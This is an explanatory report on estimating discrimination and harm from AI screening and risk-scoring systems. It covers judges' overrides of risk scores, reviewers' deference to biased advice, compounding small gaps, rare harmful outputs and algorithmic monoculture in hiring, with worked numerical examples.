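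In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. The law made release without cash bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could override the default if they gave a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail, but only slightly increased the number of people released. The effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose, and racial disparities in detention did not change once she accounted for different trends across regions.

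Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that racial disparities in initial bail decisions increased under the same law. Part of the increase arose because judges in counties with a larger white population changed their practice more, which can create a statewide gap even if each judge treats everyone alike. The rest arose because judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with a moderate risk score than for similar white defendants.

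A test of the scores alone would miss this second effect. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants as moderate risk and recommends releasing all of them without cash bail. If judges override 40% of the recommendations for Black defendants and 30% of those for white defendants, they release 600 Black and 700 white defendants without cash bail. The decisions then have a racial gap of 10 percentage points, even though the recommendations have none.

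Judges can also depart from a score because they have aims other than preventing reoffending. Virginia uses risk scores in sentencing to help identify people convicted of nonviolent crimes who could safely avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that young people received higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often treated them leniently because they considered them less to blame. A back-test that counts every such decision as a mistake about risk will overestimate the tool's benefits. Racial disparities also appeared to grow in the courts that used the scores most.

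These courts did not use the model from the New York back-test, so their results do not show that the back-test was wrong. Kentucky and Virginia used simpler scoring systems under different laws, and Virginia's was for sentencing rather than bail. The studies do show that forecasters need to estimate how often decision-makers will follow the system and for whom they will make exceptions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct way to do this, using a randomised trial in which judges received risk recommendations in only some cases. The recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judges' decisions on cash bail.

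### Whether human reviewers correct biased advice

Developers often present human review as a safeguard. Amsterdam promised in its register entry that an employee would check every flagged application before a full investigation, and that staff would receive training and instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much. This safeguard works only if reviewers notice bias and act on it.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring decisions. In the study, 528 people chose between candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Names and affinity group memberships indicated whether candidates were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers controlled the quality of the résumés. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, participants chose candidates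 from each group at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

The participants had no real vacancy to fill, and the 90% figure comes from the condition with the strongest effect, so it does not predict how often a recruiter will follow a screener. The comparison with the unaided group is more informative, because it shows that people with no racial preference on their own acquired one from the advice. An employer therefore can't assume that fair-minded recruiters will correct for a biased system's advice. Taking a test of unconscious associations before starting may help. Participants who did so were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status.

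Professional experience may not stop people from deferring to AI. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI could still accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent.

Reviewers sometimes correct a system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores calls to a child welfare hotline, and call workers decide which families to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of these decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 percentage points, but it would have been 20 if the workers had always followed the model. Interviews suggested that the workers looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they knew of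 the model's limitations.

One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline workers had more information of their own. They had heard what the caller reported and knew what the model left out, while the hiring participants were comparing similar résumés and had little reason to prefer one candidate over another. When the evidence is this balanced, a recommendation can easily decide the choice. Recruiters who skim hundreds of résumés are probably closer to the hiring participants, though no study here tested that directly.

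Reviewers also can't correct rejections they never see. The invented screener recommends 400,000 applications from other applicants and 96,000 from group B. It does not recommend another 104,000 from group B, and some employers reject such applications automatically. If recruiters interview 80% of the recommended applicants in each group, 40% of the other applicants and 38.4% of group B get interviews, and the impact ratio remains 0.96. To close the gap while still interviewing 80% of the other recommended applicants, recruiters would have to interview 83.3% of those from group B. If they interview only 75% of those from group B, the ratio falls to 0.90.

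### A wider range for the invented screener

The screener's forecast of a gap of 1 to 3 percentage points against group B made no allowance for changes after launch.

Asiaee and Aryan's formula shows how easily the gap could move. Suppose the screener recommends 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, in every group. If half of the other applicants are qualified, it recommends 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of them. It recommends 48% of group B if 46.7% of that group's applicants are qualified. Now suppose that proportion changes after launch while everything else stays the same:

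| Qualified applicants in group B | Recommended | Gap | Change in recommendations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.3% | 46% | 4 points against group B | 8,000 fewer |
| 46.7% | 48% | 2 points against group B | 4,000 fewer |
| 51.7% | 51% | 1 point in favour of group B | 2,000 more |

The last column compares group B's recommendation rate with a rate of 50% on 200,000 applications. A recruitment drive that attracts many beginners from group B, or a layoff that sends experienced people back to the job market, could plausibly cause a shift of this size. The screener's error rates remain equal for both groups in every row, so a developer who tracked only those rates would not notice the shift.

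The developer might therefore widen the forecast to between 1 point in favour of group B and 4 points against it. These limits are only illustrative. A real developer could base them on how much the mix of qualifications has varied between employers and from year to year. It would also have to consider customers' own prompts and cut-offs, which can change a gap by more than this.

Some methods calculate a worst case. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) estimates how unfair a model could become if its data changed by up to a chosen amount. The researchers drew 1,000 records from a set of credit data, trained a model on them, and repeated this 10,000 times. The worst-case estimate was usually higher than the unfairness measured on the full dataset, as intended. But the small samples and the full dataset came from the same source, so the experiment tested whether the estimate protects against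 an unlucky sample, not whether it protects against real change. The user also has to choose how much change to allow for, which is the hard part of the forecast.

Testing more pairs before launch would not narrow the new range much, because most of the added uncertainty is about who will apply and what employers will do. The developer can learn that only from employers' records and from the first months of use.

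## Estimating total harm as use grows

The forecast for the hypothetical screener ranges from 2,000 more recommendations a year for group B to 8,000 fewer, assuming the group submits 200,000 applications a year. Wider use can increase harm in three ways: the system makes decisions about more people, the same people face a small gap in many decisions, and outputs too rare to appear in a test become likely to occur.

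### More people affected

If applications increase tenfold and the gap stays at 2 points, group B's estimated loss grows from 4,000 recommendations a year to 40,000, with a range from 20,000 more recommendations to 80,000 fewer. The range stays as wide relative to the estimate because an error in the measured gap applies to every application.

The 4,000 is the net number of lost recommendations. In the developer's audit of 1,000 pairs, applicants lost a recommendation because of the sign of belonging to group B in 40 pairs and gained one in 20. At the same rates, 8,000 of the group's 200,000 applications would lose a recommendation because of that sign and 4,000 would gain one, though some of these differences may be random. The net figure describes the effect on the group as a whole, but 8,000 is closer to the number of applications that the screener treats worse.

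One person can also submit many applications. If each applicant from group B applies 20 times, the 200,000 applications come from 10,000 people. The lost recommendations could fall on 4,000 people who lose one each or on 200 who lose 20 each, depending partly on how many employers use the same system.

A group also loses fewer jobs than recommendations, because many recommended applicants are rejected at later stages. Suppose five more stages follow the screener, and half of the remaining applicants from every group pass each one. With no gap at screening, employers would hire 3,125 applicants from group B. With a 2-point gap they would hire 3,000, so the group would lose 4,000 recommendations but 125 jobs. If employers have a fixed number of vacancies, they will hire slightly more of the applicants whom the screener did recommend, and the group's loss will fall to about 100 jobs, which will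 go to other applicants.

The developer also has to compare the total with the old process, employer by employer. Suppose half of group B's applications go to employers whose recruiters had no gap, and half to employers whose recruiters had a 4-point gap. If the screener has a 2-point gap everywhere, the group loses 2,000 recommendations at the first set of employers and gains 2,000 at the second, for a net change of zero.

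For the same reason, the developer can't simply scale up the first year's result. The same screener could do net harm in its first year and net good in its third if the first customers had fair recruiters and later customers did not.

### Small gaps at successive stages

Now suppose all six stages have the same gap as the screener. Each stage passes 48% of group B applicants who reach it and 50% of other applicants who reach it.

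| After stage | Other applicants left | Group B applicants left | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 96,000 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 46,080 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 22,118 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 10,617 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 5,096 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 12,500 | 2,446 | 0.78 |

The final ratio is 0.96 to the sixth power, or 0.78, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Group B now loses 679 jobs instead of 125. An auditor who checked each stage separately would find a ratio of 0.96 every time and see no reason to investigate.

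Multiplying the ratios gives the correct total only if each ratio describes the applicants who reach that stage. The effects of two stages that penalise the same thing may not compound. If the screener has rejected everyone with a career gap, an interviewer who dislikes career gaps has nobody left to reject for that reason. An unfair early stage can also leave group B with stronger candidates on average, who then do better at a fair later stage. A developer who tests all six stages on the original pool of applicants could therefore overestimate the total effect.

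### Simulations of small biases in promotion

Small gaps can also accumulate through promotion, because a company rates the same people repeatedly. Martell, Lane and Emrich simulated this in 1996, and Valian describes the simulation in *The Advancement of Women in Science and Engineering*. The imaginary company started with equal numbers of men and women at each of its eight levels, and a bias in favour of men accounted for 1% of the variance. By the time the whole workforce had turned over, the top level was 65% male.

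Valian calls this bias tiny, but 1% of the variance is more than it sounds. For two groups of equal size whose scores follow normal distributions with the same spread,

share of variance = *d*² / (*d*² + 4)

where *d* is the difference between the average scores, in standard deviations. A share of 1% gives a *d* of 0.2. If a company promotes the top half of its staff, 54% of men and 46% of women move up, an impact ratio of 0.85. If it promotes only the top tenth, the ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule in a single round. The invented screener's rates of 50% and 48% correspond to a *d* of only 0.05. The simulated bias was therefore four times as large, and its result can't be read as a forecast for gaps as small as the screener's.

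In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the simulation to find out what its result depended on. The men's advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to build up. It also required a constant gap in average ratings between men and women, an equal spread of ratings in both groups, and a low, constant rate of people leaving at random. The effect shrank when more people left, or when leaving depended more on performance.

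A difference in spread can matter more than a difference in averages. Suppose men and women have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 1.2 for men and 1 for women. At a cut-off of 2 above the average, 4.8% of men and 2.3% of women pass, so 68% of those who pass are men. If both standard deviations were 1 and men's average were 0.2 higher, 62% of those who pass would be men.

A résumé screener could produce such a difference if it recognised less of what group B's applicants write and gave most of them middling scores. Testing it with a cut-off that passes half of all applicants would show no gap, but a gap would appear once an employer used the same scores to choose the top few per cent.

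Two of the original authors later tested whether bias in ratings alone could explain the shortage of women at the top. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) modelled companies with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers. Women tended to hold a smaller share of senior posts in the larger companies, where reaching the top takes more rounds of competition. But even with a rating bias worth 5% of the variance, women's share of upper-level posts stayed above the researchers' target of 17%. Dividing jobs into line posts, which run the business, and supporting staff posts reduced women to 25–30% of chief executives without any bias in ratings. Combining that division with the 5% bias reduced their share to 5–10%.

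How often a bias applies can matter more than its size. *Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) simulated employees whose projects succeeded half the time, regardless of gender. Gender explained about 2% of the variation in credit for projects, which gave men an average advantage of 3%. In every promotion cycle, 15% of employees at each level left at random. Men came to dominate the upper levels. Small biases that applied often, such as giving women less credit for success, had more effect than unequal access to special projects, which counted three times as much but came up rarely. The women who reached the top had more successes than the men there, as one would expect if unfair early rounds let through only the strongest women.

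These results follow from the rules the researchers chose, and none of the simulations modelled an AI system. The simulations assume a constant gap, which might be more realistic for a company that uses one model for every performance review than for one with hundreds of managers who have different biases. Even so, a forecast for the first year should include only that year's promotion rounds.

### Rare outputs

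The invented screener also writes a short reason for each score, and a few of those reasons might demean the applicant. Suppose this happens once in every 100,000 reasons about group B. A test on 1,000 of the group's résumés has a 99% chance of finding nothing. Over 200,000 applications, the expected number is two, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200,000 = 86%

One measure of toxicity in *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, is the probability that at least one of *k* outputs is toxic. This probability rises with *k*, so a figure from a small test understates the toxic text that a large number of users will encounter.

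Average gaps and rare outputs need different methods of estimation. An average gap comes from ordinary cases, so evaluators can measure it in a random sample of a few thousand and multiply to estimate the total. A rare output may come from a handful of unusual résumés that the sample doesn't contain. If a test of 1,000 finds no demeaning reasons, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, or 600 a year for group B. Deliberately searching for bad outputs can show that they are possible, but not how often they will occur. The impact ratio doesn't measure their frequency either, since a recommended applicant can also receive a demeaning reason.

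Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries. Most of them worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and they tested its Claude models. The method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model will produce the unwanted output. A query that gets a harmless answer almost every time can still have a small probability of a harmful one.
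2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve to show how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

The curve is based on the assumption that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁵. The exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If it falls by a sixth twice more, to 4.17 and then 3.47, the worst query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

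When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, their forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 3,000 would fall within it even if the true risk were 1 in 300 or 1 in 30,000.

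The method also assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. For the screener, a new customer in another country could bring résumés unlike any in the test. The largest deployments in their experiments had only about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far short of the billions that popular models receive.

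Estimating each query's probability by brute-force sampling takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of any harmful answer more efficiently. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. An answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals.

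Their results show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Wording mattered too. When another model was asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was zero for the original wording and 14% for the worst of 25 rewordings. That request asks for demeaning content, so the result doesn't show how often a model demeans someone unprompted.

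Angell and colleagues also used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would usually have been in both groups. Predicting the risk in new users' requests would be a harder test.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs no access to a model's internals. They generate random prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, explore similar prompts, and repeat. If they keep a tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They applied the method to overlong and repetitive answers. They warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use, because the prompts are artificial.

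Automatic scoring can make these extrapolations unreliable. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), a toxicity classifier gave very different toxic texts almost the same score, close to its maximum of 1. A curve fitted to such scores mostly reflects the classifier's upper limit rather than the model's behaviour. Developers who use toxicity scores to look for demeaning outputs could have the same problem.

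Jones and colleagues, Angell and colleagues, and Eshra and colleagues did not test forecasts of discrimination, and comparing groups would take more precision than they report. Suppose the screener demeans 1 in 100,000 applicants from group B and 1 in 200,000 others, so the true rate is twice as high for group B. If each forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimated ratio could range from 0.02 to 200. Such forecasts might help a developer decide whether to filter out demeaning text, but they couldn't show which group would receive more of it.

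## When many organisations use the same system

The hypothetical screener's lost recommendations could be spread thinly across group B, or the same few people could lose out repeatedly and may end up with no recommendations at all. Which of these is closer to what happens depends largely on whether the employers make separate judgements or all repeat the same one.

### How shared software could shut people out

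Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field if they all grow the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to systems that are merely similar, for example because they were trained on the same data.

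The harm critics most often predict is systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to turns them down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, a jobseeker who was rejected by one firm after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemingly marked him down because of a mental health condition. A US lawsuit against the software company Workday makes a similar complaint.

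Kleinberg and Raghavan mention such cases as a common worry, but their result is about employers. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared one. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, each firm can be better off using the shared ranking whatever the other does, even though the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. This happens because the firm that hires second takes the next candidate on the same list, including any mistakes in it, whereas a separate ranking would have given it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

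The argument about individuals comes mainly from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) summarises their view that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high. The paper adds that a screening tool works as a bottleneck, whose severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access. A tool that is a mild bottleneck when one employer treats it as advice becomes a severe one if every employer in an industry automatically rejects the people it doesn't recommend.

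To measure the effect, Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of systemic rejection by the rate that independent decisions would produce. Suppose, in an invented example, that every employer rejects half its applicants and each person applies for ten jobs. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject a given person is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Now suppose a factor shared by all ten employers settles every outcome for 8% of applicants. Half of that 8% get ten rejections and the other half get none, while decisions about everyone else remain independent. The share of people with ten rejections is

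0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.5^10 = 4.1%

This is about 42 times the independent rate. Yet each employer still rejects exactly half its applicants, so none would notice a change in its own records.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing data raises this ratio. They trained models to make several different predictions from German credit records and US census data. In one version, all the models were trained on the same people's records, while in the other, each model was trained on records of different people from the same source. Sharing records usually raised the ratio, although the models' error rates were nearly identical in both versions.

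Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In a test on photographs, models built from a shared pretrained model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. In the census data, the ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, for which it stayed near 1. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

### The pymetrics study

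These experiments used standard research datasets. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed real recommendations from pymetrics, a hiring software company. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants to pymetrics's clients play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They treated everyone else as rejected, since positions received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not review them all.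 They did not see whom the employers later interviewed or hired.

The table compares results pooled across all positions with results for each position separately. A position counts as showing adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Impact ratio, all positions | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
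|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Every overall ratio passes the four-fifths rule comfortably. Bommasani and colleagues also report an average across positions, which for Black applicants is lower, at 0.84, but still passes. Yet 10.62% of the positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

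An invented example shows how pooling hides a gap. Suppose two positions each receive 1,000 applications from Black people and 1,000 from white people.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| Position B | 500 | 600 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 1,100 | 1,020 | 0.93 |

Position A fails the four-fifths rule, but this doesn't show in the total because Black applicants have an advantage at position B. That advantage doesn't help the Black applicants rejected for position A unless they also applied for position B.

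US guidelines apply the rule to each job, but researchers from pymetrics had previously published only pooled results. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and its guidance appears to let an auditor combine a vendor's data from several employers. A vendor could therefore correctly forecast an overall ratio of 0.90 while dozens of its customers have ratios below 0.8.

Combining race with gender makes the problem look worse. Few positions had an adverse impact on women as a whole, but 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women. Part of this increase may come from the method, which compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. Splitting the applicants into more groups tends to raise that highest rate through chance variation alone.

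About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had reported theirs, and they expect their totals to understate the problem. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race do better or worse at the games than those who don't.

### Ten applications and no recommendation

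Because each applicant had an identification number, the researchers could follow people across employers. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten.

To judge whether these rates were high, they calculated an independence baseline. For each applicant, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied for, which gives the chance of being rejected from all of them if the decisions were unrelated. For three positions with rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, the chance is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%. The baseline is the average of these chances across applicants. The observed rate exceeded the baseline for every number of applications.

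The 4% figure represents only about 21 people, because about 84% of applicants applied for just one position and only 522 applied for exactly ten. If each position rejected half its applicants and the decisions were independent, fewer than one of the 522 would be expected to receive no recommendation. The excess is therefore too large to be chance, but the exact rate is uncertain.

The 522 may also be unrepresentative. Someone who gets a job after two applications usually stops applying, so people who reach ten applications probably include more than their share of those who do badly at the games. The researchers avoided this problem by asking pymetrics to run a simulation with 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, which produced results for 939 people on 495 models. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models, or about 11%.

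Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers limited each applicant to models that had also assessed other applicants to the same positions, an average of 145 models per person. They then drew models at random from each applicant's set. The share of applicants without any recommendation fell below 0.1% at 25 applications each, compared with 10 under the independence baseline.

A few people with low scores can account for much of this difference. If the least successful applicant picked 25 of the 495 models at random, the chance that all 25 would reject them would be about 6%. For an applicant whom half the models recommend, the chance would be about 3 in 100 million.

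### Whether sharing a vendor caused the rejections

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that relying on a single vendor produces these repeated rejections. This could plausibly happen in two ways. Some employers used exactly the same model. The researchers found 42 models that more than one company shared, though few people applied to two companies using the same one. More often, employers used different models that scored the same game results. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them with every client for most of a year.

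But real applicants also differ in ways that would lead unconnected employers to agree. Suppose, in an invented example, that ten recruiters never communicate and share no software. Half of the applicants are strong, and each recruiter accepts a strong applicant 78% of the time. The other half are weak, and each recruiter accepts a weak applicant 22% of the time. Every recruiter rejects half of all applicants, just as in the earlier example. The share of people with ten rejections is

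0.5 × 0.78^10 + 0.5 × 0.22^10 = 4.2%

This is almost the same as the 4.1% that the shared factor produced. A rate above the independence baseline shows that decisions agree, but not why they agree.

To show that ordinary hiring doesn't produce such agreement, Bommasani and colleagues used the fictitious applications from Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment. The rate of systemic rejection in that data closely matched the baseline. For ten applications, for example, the baseline was 6.4% and the observed rate was 3.2%, based on 124 cases.

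That match is less informative than it seems, because Kline and colleagues had built the résumés to be equally appealing. With no strong or weak applicants, employers had little to agree about except the signs of race, age and other traits that the experiment varied. Each "applicant" was also a composite. The experiment rarely sent the same résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as one person's if they matched on name, race, gender and several other details.

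The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of sharing a vendor from that of differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and that this limits their finding on systemic rejection but not the one on adverse impact. A better test would follow the same people through several vendors' tools, or through an industry before and after its employers switched to one vendor. Letting a random sample of applicants replay the games would also show how much of the agreement comes from a single sitting.

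### The case for shared systems

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture increases systemic exclusion. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that defined the term.) They argue that who gets a job matters more than who passes a screening stage, and that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether employers use one algorithm or many.

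Their simplest example has three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one in three either way. Even with a shared ranking, rejection by the first firm doesn't guarantee rejection by the second, because the runner-up moves to the top of the list once the first firm has hired.

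For social groups, they conclude that sharing one algorithm can either raise or lower the risk that a whole group is shut out. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm does this, a shared one can't exclude an entire group, but a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm produces all the results.

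Shared systems can also benefit applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) analyses a model in which everyone who gets a job under monoculture, where all firms use the same evaluation, gets their first choice, because a score high enough for one firm is high enough for all. When firms evaluate applicants separately, many people have to settle for a less preferred firm. Sending more applications also helps less under monoculture, which reduces the advantage of people who can apply to many firms.

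In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in simulations with real résumés. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When all the firms used the same language model, they were about twice as likely.

These gains go to people who receive offers. Peng and Garg find that some applicants become less likely to get any job, and that monoculture is more likely to exclude people whom firms would hire if they could judge everyone perfectly. They also say their results don't address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or socioeconomic bias. A fairness forecast concerns who misses out, so it can't rely on the total staying the same.

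The total number of people hired may also change. Suppose two employers can each interview ten people. The ten applicants with the highest shared scores each have a 50% chance of passing, the next ten each have a 40% chance, and anyone who would pass at one employer would pass at the other. If both employers interview the top ten, they can expect to hire five people between them, compared with nine if one of them interviews the next ten instead.

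Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that employers who avoid crowded candidates in this way recover nearly all the lost hires. But employers would need to know how many competitors were interviewing each candidate. Baek and colleagues find that employers generally can't work this out from their own records, so the company running the hiring platform would have to tell them.

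The critics' argument changes how to read the pymetrics result. The people with ten rejections failed a first screening for ten positions, and some may have found work elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan accept that passing a screening can have some value in itself, since an interview gives practice and encouragement. But a forecast should state whether it predicts missed recommendations or missed jobs, because the evidence for missed recommendations is much stronger.

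### Models from different developers

An employer that wants to avoid repeating its competitors' decisions might choose a different vendor. This helps only if the vendors' models disagree, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of the agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

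They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers share one model, 75% of applicants get no interview, because all the employers interview the same quarter. If each employer chooses at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none, so varying the models removed most, but far from all, of the exclusion in the simulation. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

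Other figures on correlated errors are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues compared the models' résumé ratings with a person's ratings and found that the differences were strongly correlated across models. But if the person mistakenly gives a good résumé 3 out of 10 and two unrelated models both give it about 6, both models appear to have made the same error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The error is the model's probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Two models that gave every question a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcomes enter both calculations. Without a comparison that allows for this, the correlations don't show how much the models share particular misjudgements.

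*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on groups. The researchers had ten open models, each from a different developer, choose which of two candidates to call for an interview, across 76 occupations. The researchers varied the signs of race, gender and age on one candidate's profile and repeated each choice 20 times, switching the order of the candidates halfway. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

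They ran this test on two versions of each model, a base version trained only to predict text and a post-trained version trained further to be a usable assistant. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained ones. If each model were independently equally likely to favour either candidate, the rate would be about 1%.

Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications. The match between a candidate's background and the job explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3% in the base models. Employers would usually want qualifications to count for more. This finding also supports the doubt about the pymetrics result, since separate systems that all get better at identifying suitable candidates will reject more of the same people.

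Qualifications can't explain the differences between groups, however, because every group had the same set of profiles. Among post-trained models, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across eight combinations of race, gender and age. Age mattered most. Exclusion rates averaged 20.1% for older candidates, whose graduation dates implied they were 45 to 58, and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. All ten post-trained models were less likely to choose older candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The models tended to favour Black and female candidates.

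An audit that tests only race and gender would miss this age gap, and an audit of one model would not show that the others have a gap in the same direction. Kline and colleagues found that human employers vary more in whom they disadvantage, so someone whom one employer treats unfairly has a better chance with the next. Bone and colleagues tested fairly small models on short profiles, and choosing between two candidates is simpler than filling a real vacancy. Their rates are therefore not a forecast for any labour market, but the age gap is worth testing for because it ran in the same direction across the models.

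### Counting people as well as applications

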